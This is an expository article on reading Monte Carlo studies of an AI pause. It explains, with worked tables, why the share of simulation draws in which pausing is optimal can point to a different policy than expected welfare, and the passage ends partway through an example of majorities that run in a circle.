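# The Share of Simulations Favoring an AI Pause and the Policy with the Highest Expected Welfare

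## What a Monte Carlo study of an AI pause computes

An AI pause is a policy under which the developers of the most capable AI systems stop training stronger ones for a time, voluntarily or because a law requires it. To judge whether a pause would do more good than harm, economists build models that put economic growth and the risk of catastrophe on one scale. These models need inputs that nobody has measured, such as the yearly chance that advanced AI causes human extinction. Modelers often handle this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which they pick the uncertain inputs at random many times, run the model on each set, and look at how the results vary. They often report the main result as a percentage, for instance that pausing is optimal in 30% of the runs.

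How people read such a percentage matters more now that companies and governments are deciding whether to slow AI development. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it makes models more capable, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. By November 30, Anthropic had put off the first training stage of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*.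 Economists are publishing models of pauses in the same months, and an official who reads "optimal in 30% of simulations" could easily take it as advice not to pause, although the figure alone is not advice for or against a pause.

### Growth against catastrophe

In these models, continuing AI development raises consumption (the goods and services people enjoy) but carries some chance of extinction. Pausing lowers that chance but delays the benefits.

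How much a pause lowers the risk depends on where the risk comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the risk from using a model of a given ability, which builds up each month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which builds up with each advance. A pause removes the training risk while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. The lasting benefit comes from safety research done during the pause, which in Gan's model lowers the risk from every later system. If that research is unproductive, the extra months help little. Rivals also limit the time available. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of joint and one-sided pauses, a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

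Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reduces the tradeoff to choosing how many years to run a technology that raises growth to 10% a year and brings a fixed yearly chance of extinction. The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts that value at about six in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is ten. With logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing), society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is only five, and society should stop at once. If wellbeing levels off faster as people get richer, even the 1% risk justifies only about four and a half years. Jones calls the two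 risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how strongly the answer depends on them. He also remarks that waiting until the risk has fallen may be the best course.

In later work, the best policy also depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that if the extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI (AI able to do all economically valuable work) at all. The result reverses only if they assume that wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows.

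### Policies, draws and welfare

A yearly risk of 1% and a yearly risk of 2% lead to opposite advice, and no one knows which is closer to the truth. A Monte Carlo study replaces the few hand-picked cases with a large random sample. Jones took this step in later work.

A *policy*, written *a*, is an option the decision-maker can choose before knowing the true values of the inputs. Continue, slow down and halt are policies. So is a rule such as "halt for a year, then resume if the AI systems pass their safety tests", because a government will see the test results. "Continue if the yearly risk is 1% and halt if it is 2%" is not a policy, because nobody can observe the yearly risk.

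θ (theta) stands for one complete set of values for the uncertain inputs. In Jones's model, θ would contain the growth rate, the yearly extinction risk, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, and the value of a year of life. A *prior distribution* assigns a probability to each possible θ, based on what the modeler believes before further evidence comes in. Extinction risk has no track record to estimate from, so its prior has to rest on judgment. (Gan takes the numbers for his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that they are judgments.) The prior also has to describe how the inputs vary together. Jones points out that the worlds in which AI raises living standards most seem to be the ones in which it is most dangerous. A modeler who draws growth and risk independently will therefore simulate too many worlds with fast, safe growth.

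A *parameter draw* is one θ picked at random from the prior. For every draw and every policy the model then returns *welfare*, written W(a, θ): how good things are expected to be under policy *a* if θ holds the true values. In Jones's simple model the policy is the number of years T, and the formula is short:

W(T, θ) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The term e^(−δT) is the probability that humanity survives T years at yearly risk δ. The last term, u(c₀e^(gT)), is one person's yearly wellbeing after consumption has grown from c₀ at rate g for T years. N is the number of people, and dividing by the discount rate ρ converts an endless stream of yearly wellbeing into a present value. Welfare is zero if humanity goes extinct.

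The formula for W already averages over survival and extinction, so each draw of θ sets the probability of extinction but not whether it occurs. Such a study therefore involves two kinds of uncertainty: the risk of extinction, which is included in W, and the modeler's uncertainty about θ, which appears as differences between draws. Most misreadings of the results come from confusing the two.

### Two ways to summarize the runs

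Picture the finished simulation as a table with a row for each draw, a column for each policy, and welfare in the cells.

To get the *share of draws*, the modeler goes along each row and marks the policy with the highest welfare. That policy is the *per-draw optimum*, the one to choose if that row's θ were known to be true. The share of draws for policy *a* is the fraction of rows in which *a* has the mark:

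share of draws for a = Pr(a is best in θ)

To get *expected welfare*, the modeler goes down each column and takes the average:

expected welfare of a = E[W(a, θ)]

The simulation draws likely values of θ more often than unlikely ones, so a plain average over the rows already weights each θ by its prior probability. The policy with the highest column average is the *expected-welfare optimum*. Each row has its own per-draw optimum, but the whole table has only one expected-welfare optimum, barring ties.

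Both figures come from the same cells. The share uses only the order of the policies within each row, while the average uses the welfare amounts, so a narrow win counts as much as an enormous one in the share but affects expected welfare much less. Taking more draws makes both figures more precise estimates of what the chosen prior implies, but it doesn't correct a poor prior.

One argument for choosing policy by expected welfare is consistency. Within each draw, Jones's planner already weighs extinction and survival by their probabilities, and averaging over θ extends this to uncertainty about the parameters. It would be odd to weigh a 1% chance of extinction by its probability but handle a 50% chance that the risk is really 2% by counting the draws that favor each policy. Some economists use other criteria. Gan looks for rules whose guarantees hold at every level of safety productivity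 the regulator cannot rule out. He reports risk and the value of AI services separately, without combining them into a single welfare number, so neither a share of draws favoring a pause nor an expected welfare can be computed.

### What the share is not

The share of draws favoring a pause is different from the probability of catastrophe, another percentage that often appears in the same discussions, and the two can be far apart. Growiec and Prettner note that people typically use "p(doom)" for the probability of human extinction within this century. The probability of catastrophe depends on the policy. In Gan's scenario, it is 75% at full speed and 8% under one of the rules he studies. A simulation can produce such a figure by averaging the extinction chance under a given policy over all the draws.

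Jones's results show that the share of draws favoring a pause can be far above or far below p(doom). In a second version of his model, society takes a one-time extinction risk when it adopts AI, and he computes the largest risk worth taking. With AI-driven growth of 10% and no gain in life expectancy, the limit is 35% when utility is close to logarithmic and 1.9% when wellbeing levels off quickly. If every draw in a study has quickly leveling utility and a 3% risk, staying away from AI is better in 100% of the draws, though adopting it would bring only a 3% chance of extinction. If every draw instead has near-logarithmic utility and a 30% risk, staying away is better in none of them.

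People also read the share as the probability that a recommendation is right, which is correct under one meaning of "right" but not another. Suppose a study recommends continuing and finds that continuing is best in 70% of draws. If the right policy is the one people would have chosen had they known θ, continuing has a 70% chance of being right, provided the prior is sound and the model is correct. If the right policy is the best choice given what anyone knows today, then within the study's model and prior, the policy with the highest expected welfare is right whether it is best in 70% of draws or 20%.

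*'The AI Dilemma'*, an online post that extends Jones's model to the timing of pauses, carries a correction from August 2025. A coding error had made the search for the best pause stop at a local optimum instead of the global one. With the error fixed, some pause is optimal in cases covered by the original results. Computing the share of draws that favor a pause would not have exposed the error, because it would have affected every draw.

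### One choice for all the draws

Counting the optimal policy in each draw also assumes that the policymaker knows which draw is true before she chooses. The same problem arose earlier in climate economics. For years, economists studied uncertainty by solving a model for the best emissions policy under many random values of, say, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and then averaging the policies. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that the policymaker in each run knows the climate's sensitivity exactly, and only the modeler is unsure which run to believe. The average therefore describes a world in which everyone learns the truth just before setting policy. Lemoine and Rudik accept the method as a test of how much a model's results depend on its assumptions, but reject it as a guide to policy under uncertainty. They contrast it with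 studies that use the same random draws to find the one policy with the highest expected welfare.

Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averaged Monte Carlo policies with the optimal policy under uncertainty in a version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. When climate damages were uncertain, averaging could give the wrong sign for the effect of uncertainty on policy. It also produced a policy that was stricter when measured by the rate of emission cuts but looser when measured by the money spent on them.

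The share of draws favoring a pause is the same kind of average, applied to a yes-or-no choice. It is the mean of the per-draw optima when pausing is coded as 1 and continuing as 0. A climate modeler who averages optimal emissions across draws gets a quantity that a government could adopt. A government cannot enact an average of 0.3 pauses, so readers treat the share as a vote that continuing wins by 70 to 30.

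A government must decide whether to pause without knowing which draw matches the real world. In Gan's model, the regulator has to write the rule before learning how productive safety research is. Being able to revise the rule later helps, and Lemoine and Rudik favor methods that let policy respond to new information, but the first decision still comes before most of the evidence. A plan that paused in the draws where the risk is high and continued in those where it is low would do at least as well on average as any real policy, but no government could carry it out. The share of draws favoring a pause is the share in which this plan would pause. The best available policy's expected loss is the average amount by which it falls short of this plan.

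## Why the policy that wins most draws can have lower expected welfare

When a study compares only two policies, pausing and continuing, each draw comes down to one number, the welfare of pausing minus the welfare of continuing:

D(θ) = W(pause, θ) − W(continue, θ)

The share of draws favoring a pause is Pr(D > 0), and pausing has the higher expected welfare when the average, E[D], is above zero. D can be positive in most draws and still average below zero. (With three or more policies the share can mislead in further ways, but two are enough to produce the conflict.)

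### Counting wins and weighing them

Let p be the share of draws in which pausing wins, G the average amount by which it wins them, and L the average amount by which it loses the rest. Then

E[D] = pG − (1 − p)L

and pausing has the higher expected welfare exactly when pG exceeds (1 − p)L. Solved for the share, the condition is p > L/(G + L). If G and L are equal, pausing needs more than 50% of the draws, and a simple majority picks the better policy. If pausing gains nine times as much where it wins as it gives up where it loses, anything over 10% will do. If the ratio is reversed, it needs more than 90%. A study that publishes p without G and L leaves the reader unable to tell which of these cases applies.

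The same rule applies when a machine-learning system acts on a prediction. A spam filter should delete a message only if the harm from losing a genuine message, times the probability that this one is genuine, is smaller than the harm from letting spam through, times the probability that it is spam. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (Bontempi, 2023) argues that the field has put enormous effort into the probabilities and far too little into the harm from each kind of error. Similarly, a reader who knows only the share of draws has a probability but no measure of the harm from a wrong choice.

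Two small examples use the same pause and differ only in what continuing brings. The welfare units are arbitrary.

| | Pausing, every draw | Continuing, 80% of draws | Continuing, other 20% | Share favoring pause | Mean, pausing | Mean, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High extinction risk in some draws | 97 | 99 | 79 | 20% | 97 | 95 |
| Explosive growth in some draws | 97 | 95 | 120 | 80% | 97 | 100 |

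In the extinction-risk example, pausing loses 2 units of welfare in 80% of draws, because AI would have been fairly safe without the delay. In the other 20%, it gains 18 units. The expected gain is 3.6 units and the expected loss is 1.6, so pausing has the higher expected welfare even though it does worse in most draws. With gains and losses of this size, pausing has the higher expected welfare whenever it wins more than 10% of draws.

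In the growth example, pausing is better by 2 units in 80% of draws, but in the other 20% it forgoes an economic boom worth 23. Averaged over all draws, the gains are 1.6 and the losses 4.6, so pausing has lower expected welfare. It would have to win more than 92% of draws to come out ahead.

The welfare assigned to the rare outcome could change a great deal without affecting the share. Suppose the modeler decides that 79 was too low and raises it to 95. Pausing still wins 20% of the draws, but continuing now averages 98.2 and becomes the better policy. The two policies have equal expected welfare when the rare outcome is valued at 89.

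This error can favor either side of the debate over a pause. Someone who wants AI development to continue could cite the extinction-risk example, where continuing wins 80% of draws, and someone who wants a pause could cite the growth example, where pausing wins 80%. Both counts would be correct, but in each example the policy that wins most draws has the lower expected welfare.

People also confuse the share of draws an option wins with its expected value in A/B tests, where companies show two versions of a product to different customers. According to *Straightforward Bayesian A/B testing with Dirichlet posteriors* (2025), managers most often ask for the probability that a change made things better, and data scientists often answer by comparing the expected values of the two versions. This is the reverse of reporting the share of draws a policy wins when the question is which policy has higher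 expected welfare.

### The median and the mean

A share above one half means that D is positive in more than half of the draws, so its median, the middle value, is also positive. The mean can still be negative, because a few very large losses can lower the mean without changing the median. In the growth example, the median of D is +2 and the mean is −3. In the extinction-risk example, the median is −2 and the mean is +2.

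The two agree when D is symmetric about its mean, so that a draw 5 units above the mean is as likely as a draw 5 units below it. The mean and the median are then the same number, and the policy that wins most draws is also the expected-welfare optimum. The standard case is the normal distribution, the bell curve. If D is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

share of draws favoring a pause = Φ(μ/σ)

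where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. If pausing is better on average by half a standard deviation, it wins 69% of the draws; by a full standard deviation, 84%. If it is worse by half a standard deviation, it wins 31%. The share passes 50% exactly when μ passes zero. Even here it gives only the ratio of μ to σ, so 84% is consistent with an average gain of 1 and with an average gain of 1,000. Bontempi uses the same formula for the chance that a noisy estimate leads to the wrong action. To get the expected harm, he then has to multiply that chance by the cost of the mistake.

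If the distribution of D is not symmetric, its mean and median can differ, but by at most one standard deviation. The policy with higher expected welfare can therefore lose most draws only if its average advantage is no larger than the standard deviation of D. In the extinction-risk example, the average difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 8. Because inputs such as the risk from AI are so uncertain, studies of a pause will often meet this condition.

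### What researchers' risk estimates imply

Published estimates of extinction risk are very lopsided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% run from 0% to 70%.

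The model in which Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk can turn these answers into a share and an average. Let U₀ be welfare if society stays away from AI, which serves here as the pause, and U₁ welfare if society adopts AI and survives. Adopting it brings extinction with probability δ, so D = U₀ − (1 − δ)U₁. At Jones's cutoff δ\*, the largest risk worth taking, D is zero, so the formula becomes

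D = (δ − δ\*) × U₁

If δ is the only uncertain input, the share of draws favoring the pause is the probability that δ exceeds δ\*, while the sign of E[D] depends on whether the mean of δ exceeds δ\*.

In one of Jones's cases, a singularity, AI immediately raises consumption without limit. If wellbeing levels off fairly quickly with wealth (a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, of 2), the cutoff is 7.1%. Suppose a modeler uses the researchers' answers as the prior, so that each draw takes one respondent's answer as the risk δ. Staying away from AI wins at most half of the draws, because at least half of the answers are 5% or lower. It wins at least 41%, because at least that share of respondents gave more than 10% in every wording of the question that Grace and colleagues tried. A count of draws therefore leans toward adopting AI. But the mean answer is 16.2%, more than twice the cutoff, so staying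 away has the higher expected welfare, by 9.1% of U₁.

Staying away can win no more than half the draws and still have higher expected welfare because its largest possible gain is much greater than its largest possible loss. Under the formula, staying away loses at most 7.1% of U₁, which happens when the singularity would have been perfectly safe, and gains 92.9% of U₁ when extinction would have been certain. Its average gain over all draws is 9.1%, and it wins at most half of them, so its average gain in the draws it wins must be at least 18%.

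With the researchers' answers as the prior, the share of draws and expected welfare favor different policies for any cutoff between 5% and 16.2%. For growth of 10% a year instead of a singularity, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%. Answers of 5% are above that cutoff, so staying away from AI wins at least half of the draws and also has the higher expected welfare. If AI causes a singularity and also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 30.4%, and adopting AI wins most draws and has the higher expected welfare.

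All of this depends on treating disagreement between researchers as one policymaker's uncertainty, with equal weight on every respondent. A policymaker who was sure that the median respondent was right would set the risk at 5% and adopt AI in the singularity case. One who distrusted only the most extreme answers would probably still not adopt it, because dropping the highest 5% of answers, all of them 70% or more, leaves a mean of between 11.8% and 13.4%, well above the 7.1% cutoff. Extinction is the only disaster in Jones's model, but the survey question also covers disempowerment, so the answers presumably overstate the risk of extinction alone.

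The two measures rarely favor different policies when the estimates are less skewed. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, whose answers have a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The count and the average would favor different policies only if the cutoff fell within that gap of 0.2 percentage points. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments and thinks they probably reflect what people have written, so their agreement is a poor reason to use a narrow prior.

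### Why the stakes are lopsided

How much better continuing can be than pausing depends on how wellbeing rises with consumption. Jones sets today's consumption, c, at 1 and a person's yearly wellbeing at 6, on a scale where death is 0. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, so even infinite consumption raises it only from 6 to 7, while extinction lowers it to 0. Draws with a high extinction risk then give D a long tail in favor of pausing, and no amount of growth can produce a similarly long tail in favor of continuing.

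With logarithmic utility, wellbeing is 6 + log c, which has no upper limit. It reaches 16 after a century of 10% growth and 8 after a century of 2% growth. With γ = 2, the corresponding values are 7.0 and 6.9. Under logarithmic utility, explosive growth (growth many times faster than in the past) can therefore create a long tail of outcomes in favor of continuing, but with γ = 2 it hardly matters.

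That tail also depends on how likely very fast growth is. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of US growth if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For 2045–49, the economists' median forecast was 3.5% a year, with a low estimate of 1.0% and a high one of 7.0%. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, with a range from 2.3% to 9.3%. Both ranges extend further above the median than below it. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' forecasts, they capped values at 10%, and the top tenth of the distribution hit that cap.

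Such a cap would distort an expected-welfare calculation more than a count of draws. If a modeler with logarithmic utility drew growth rates from the capped distribution, most draws at 10% would still favor continuing, so the share favoring a pause would barely change. But expected welfare would omit the largest gains from continuing, which would bias the comparison toward a pause.

D can be lopsided even if every input is symmetric. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) draws the extinction risk uniformly between 0% and 2%, and the fraction of it that spending could remove uniformly between 0 and 1. Their product, the removable risk, averages 0.5%, but its median is only about 0.37% because the product is high only when both inputs are high. The welfare from adopting AI, (1 − δ)U₁, is also a product.

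Expert forecasts fit Jones's remark that growth and risk probably rise together. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of forecasters, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Linking growth and risk can move the share and expected welfare in opposite directions. Suppose the extinction risk is 2% with slow growth and 10% with fast growth, which are equally likely. Let U₁ be 100 with slow growth and 140 with fast growth, and let U₀ be 95.

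If the modeler draws growth and risk independently, four cases are equally likely. Continuing yields 98 with slow growth and low risk, 90 with slow growth and high risk, 137.2 with fast growth and low risk, and 126 with fast growth and high risk, for an average of 112.8. Pausing wins only when growth is slow and risk is high, which is 25% of draws. If fast growth always comes with high risk and slow growth with low risk, only the 98 and 126 cases remain, and the average for continuing falls to 112. This correlation narrows continuing's lead in expected welfare, but it also cuts pausing's share of draws from 25% to zero.

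### Shares near 0% and 100%

No share strictly between 0% and 100% determines the sign of E[D], because the break-even share, L/(G + L), can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 depending on the sizes of G and L. If pausing wins 1% of the draws by 500 units and loses the others by 4, its expected gains are 5 and its expected losses are 3.96, so pausing has the higher expected welfare. If it wins 99% of the draws by 1 unit and loses the rest by 200, continuing has the higher expected welfare.

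Stakes this unequal are plausible where extinction is involved. Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which the extinction risk rises over time but never exceeds 0.000001, a level they call almost negligible. Their planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, particularly if she discounts the future little and AI makes the economy grow fast. A small set of draws with a much larger risk could then outweigh all the others. Bontempi derived a formula for the harm that poor estimates do when a system chooses between two actions. In some of his examples, errors in the losses assigned to the outcomes raised the expected loss to about three times the lowest achievable. This happened mainly when one state of the world was much more likely than the other, so the probabilities alone would have seemed enough to choose the action.

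The largest possible gains and losses determine how far a lopsided share can mislead. In Jones's singularity case with γ = 2, staying away from AI can never lose by more than 7.1% of U₁. If it wins 99% of the draws, following the majority therefore falls short of the better policy by at most 0.07% of U₁ on average. If it wins only 1%, following the majority means adopting AI, and the average shortfall could reach 0.93% of U₁, about thirteen times as much. In that model, a near-unanimous count is close to decisive in practice if it favors staying away, but is weaker evidence if it favors adopting AI.

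A share of exactly 100% does guarantee that pausing has higher expected welfare than continuing. D is then positive under every possible θ, so its average is positive whatever probabilities the prior assigns. Few honest priors will produce that result. In the singularity case, the share favoring staying away falls below 100% if the prior puts any weight on a risk below 7.1%. The 100% must also hold for the whole prior and not just the sample, since 10,000 draws can easily miss a rare θ under which pausing yields far less welfare than continuing.

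## Three or more policies: the best compromise may win no draw

When a study compares only two policies, one that wins no draw cannot have the higher expected welfare. With three or more, a policy can come second in every draw and still have the highest expected welfare, because different policies beat it in different draws. Moral philosophers have argued over such cases since about 1980.

### The drug that is certain not to be the best

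In an example from Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, a doctor, Jill, can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug B is certain to cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, sets a complete cure at +100, a cure with side effects at +75 and death at −100. If A and C are equally likely to be the good drug, each has an expected value of 0, against 75 for B. Jill should prescribe B, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better for him.

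Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) gives an early version of the miners case, which has the same structure. Rising floodwater has trapped ten miners, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two gates saves five lives in expectation, and closing the third saves nine. Parfit refers to a passage in Donald Regan's 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, where an agent can either try to match another person's unknown choice, for 10 or nothing, or take a certain 9.

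Parfit used the miners to reject the rule of choosing the act most likely to be *objectively right*, meaning the act one ought to do if one knew all the morally relevant facts. Choosing the policy with the largest share of draws follows the same rule, with the parameter values θ standing in for the facts. Closing the third gate has no chance of being objectively right, but Parfit thinks we should close it. His own rule is to choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, his counterpart of expected welfare.

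### Whether the facts or the evidence decide

The main reply is objectivism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whatever her evidence. Spelman writes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that the three leading theories in ethics have traditionally taken this form, and Graham (2021) tentatively defends it in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. On this view, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure. For AI policy, this means that the share of draws a policy wins is the probability that it is the right one.

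Ordinary speech partly supports objectivism. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to save the people in shaft A, and likewise for shaft B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to make one of the two gambles. But almost everyone agrees that we ought to make neither. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane found this puzzle serious enough to give up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q".

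Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, gives a less drastic answer. He argues that the two "if" statements describe what would be the best thing to happen, and that people mistake them for statements about what to do. He tests this with hindsight. If we gamble on shaft A and the miners turn out to be there, we are glad but still think the gamble was irresponsible. If we take the safe option and then learn that they were in shaft A, we don't conclude that we chose wrongly. By the same reasoning, "halting is optimal in this draw" describes what would be best if the draw were true, and even ten thousand such statements don't establish that we should halt.

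Hindsight does not always support judging an act by the evidence the agent had. Andrić contrasts the miners case with Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was and judged that he had acted wrongly when he learned the truth. Oedipus had no idea that he was missing something, whereas the rescuers know that they don't know where the miners are. An official deciding on an AI pause is like the rescuers, since she knows that the size of the risk is uncertain.

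An objectivist can also agree that Jill should prescribe B. A conscientious doctor who accepts objectivism knows that B is certain to be slightly wrong and that A and C each have an even chance of being gravely wrong. She will choose B to avoid risking a grave wrong. This requires weighing how much better or worse each drug could be, which a count of draws ignores. The dispute over "ought" therefore gives little support to choosing the policy with the largest share of draws.

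Feldman objects to expected utility on other grounds. Some utilitarians recommend it because nobody can know which act will turn out best. He replies that calculating expected utility is even harder, because it requires listing every possible outcome of every option, with a value and a probability for each. This is a serious difficulty for a doctor at a bedside and for anyone modeling AI risk. But it is no reason to prefer the share of draws, because finding the best policy in each draw requires the same list of policies, welfare estimates and prior.

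### Slowing down when AI is either safe or dangerous

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a government can continue, slow down or halt its development. Slowing down keeps most of the benefits if AI is safe and avoids most of the damage if it is dangerous. The welfare units are again arbitrary.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Share of draws | Expected welfare |
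|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 60 | 50% | 80 |
| Slow down | 90 | 86 | 0% | 88 |
| Halt | 70 | 90 | 50% | 80 |

Slowing down is better than continuing or halting by 8 units on average. It falls 10 units short of the best policy if AI is safe and 4 short if it is dangerous, while continuing and halting each fall 30 short half of the time. Someone who saw only the shares would probably think the evidence is evenly split between continuing and halting, and that slowing down is not worth discussing. Health economists have found much the same with medical treatments, where the one with the best average result is not always the one most likely to be best.

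Slowing down has the highest expected welfare whenever the probability of danger is between 28% and 83%, so the example does not depend on the two states being equally likely. At 80%, halting wins four draws out of five and slowing down still wins none, but slowing down averages 86.8, compared with 86 for halting.

A modeler who shortens a table by deleting every policy that is not the best in any single draw could therefore delete the policy with the highest expected welfare. Deleting a policy is safe only if another policy, or a lottery between other policies, does at least as well in every draw. For instance, if slowing down yielded 80 and 72 in the two states, a coin toss between continuing and halting would yield 85 and 75 on average, so slowing down could never be the best choice, whatever the probabilities. With the values in the table, no lottery between continuing and halting matches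 slowing down in both states.

Slowing down's 0% share also depends on how the modeler represents uncertainty. In the table, AI is either safe or dangerous in each draw. Another modeler with the same beliefs might treat danger as a matter of chance within each draw, as Jones does with extinction, and give it a 50% probability in every draw. Expected welfare in each draw is then 80 for continuing, 88 for slowing down and 80 for halting. Slowing down's share rises to 100%, although the beliefs and each policy's overall expected welfare are unchanged.

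### A pause that buys information

A fourth policy is to pause, find out whether AI is safe, and then continue or halt accordingly. If the tests reduce welfare by 3 units, this policy yields 97 when AI is safe and 87 when it is dangerous. Its average of 92 is the highest of the four, but it too wins no draw, because continuing yields 100 when AI is safe and halting yields 90 when it is dangerous. Any loss from testing, however small, would keep it from winning, because in every draw it yields the welfare of the best policy minus that loss. The pause has higher expected welfare than slowing down as long as the loss is less than 7 units.

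Real safety tests make mistakes. Suppose they are right 90% of the time, whether AI is safe or dangerous, and the government continues after a good result and halts after a bad one. The pause then yields 94 on average if AI is safe and 84 if it is dangerous. Its mean is 89, still slightly better than slowing down without tests. If the tests are right only 80% of the time, a bad result is too weak as evidence to justify halting, and the best response to it is to slow down. The pause then averages only 86.4, which is worse than slowing down from the start. Whether the pause is better than slowing down therefore depends on how accurate the tests are, but its share of draws is zero in both cases.

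This happens because θ is known within each draw, so using resources to learn it or to insure against being wrong about it is wasteful there. Expected welfare includes the benefits of learning and insurance.

A pause can still win draws for other reasons, such as safety research that makes later systems less dangerous. If that research also showed how dangerous the systems are, the share of draws would leave out the value of learning this. The share therefore omits part of the case for a pause meant partly to measure the risk. It would also omit part of the case for continuing if people learned about the danger mainly by using the systems.

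### Adding policies to the list

Jill's three drugs are a simplification. Feldman notes that doctors in the United States can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in any dose or combination, and a government also has many ways to restrain AI development. Every study has to select a few of these policies, and its selection affects the share of simulations that favor each one.

Suppose halting is best in 60% of draws and continuing in 40%. The modeler then replaces "halt" with two nearly identical versions, one lasting 12 months and the other 13, and each is slightly better than the other in half of the draws where halting wins. Each version now wins 30% of draws, so continuing leads with 40%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Expected welfare is unchanged for continuing and about the same for each version of halting as for the original halt.

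Elections in which each voter names one candidate have the same weakness. Two similar candidates divide their supporters, and a compromise candidate whom everyone ranks second gets no votes.

Adding a policy quite unlike the others can also change how they rank by share of draws. Cherry's *Apple Pie Paradox* works through an example from a 1972 talk by the statistician Colin Blyth, in which a diner rates pies from 1 to 6. Apple pie always gets a 3. Blueberry pie gets a 5 on 49% of occasions and a 1 on the rest. Cherry pie gets a 2 on 56% of occasions, a 4 on 22% and a 6 on 22%. The ratings vary independently. With all three on the menu, blueberry is the most likely to be the best, at 38%, against 33% for cherry and 29% for apple. If the restaurant runs out of apple or cherry, blueberry is less likely to be the best than the other remaining pie, by 49% to 51% against apple and 38% to 62% against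 cherry. Blueberry also has the lowest average rating, 2.96 against 3.00 for apple and 3.32 for cherry. If the pies were policies, the one with the largest share of draws would have the lowest expected welfare and would win fewer draws than either of the others in a two-policy study.

We could group similar policies and report the share of draws in which some kind of pause is best. This would stop similar policies from splitting draws between them, but a government has to adopt one particular pause. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, a rival is close behind, so six months of safety work helps a little, but a two-year pause lets the rival overtake. In the other, the rival is far behind but safety research needs two years to produce anything, so a six-month pause only delays the benefits of AI.

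| Policy | Rival close behind | Rival far behind | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pause for 6 months | 91 | 86 | 88.5 |
| Pause for 24 months | 60 | 94 | 77 |

One of the two pauses is best in every draw, but continuing has higher expected welfare than either. A 100% share guarantees that a pause has higher expected welfare than continuing when a study compares only those two policies, but not when the 100% is the sum of several pauses' shares.

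The length of a pause can also vary continuously, and then almost every exact length is best in almost no draws. Jones's model, in which society chooses how many years to run AI, has the same feature. With his 10% growth and logarithmic utility, suppose for illustration that the yearly extinction risk is equally likely to be anything from 0.5% to 2%. When the risk is above 1.67%, which happens in 22% of draws, society should stop at once. In the other draws, the best duration ranges from just above zero to 140 years and is different for every level of risk. Stopping at once is therefore the best choice in far more draws than any other duration. But the single duration with the highest expected welfare is about 23 years, which yields about 4% more welfare than stopping at once. Only about 1% of draws have a best duration within six months of 23 years.

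Grouping the durations into bands gives larger shares, but the band width then determines which policy leads. With ten-year bands, stopping at once still leads, with 22% against 16% for running AI for up to ten years. With twenty-year bands, running AI for up to twenty years leads with 28%.

### Majorities that run in a circle

A modeler could avoid some of these problems by comparing policies two at a time, because adding a third policy does not change how the first two compare. But these comparisons can contradict each other. Suppose three states are equally likely and the three policies yield the following welfare.

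| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 60 | 74 | 78 |
| Slow down | 90 | 90 | 72 | 84 |
| Halt | 70 | 85 | 85 | 80 |

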